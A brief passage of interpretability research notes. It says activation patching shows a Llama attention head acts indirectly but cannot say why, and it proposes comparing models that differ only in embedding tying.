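Patching can show that the Llama head acts indirectly, but not why. The reason might be Llama's untied embeddings or its 20 extra layers. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same patches on models that differ only in tying.
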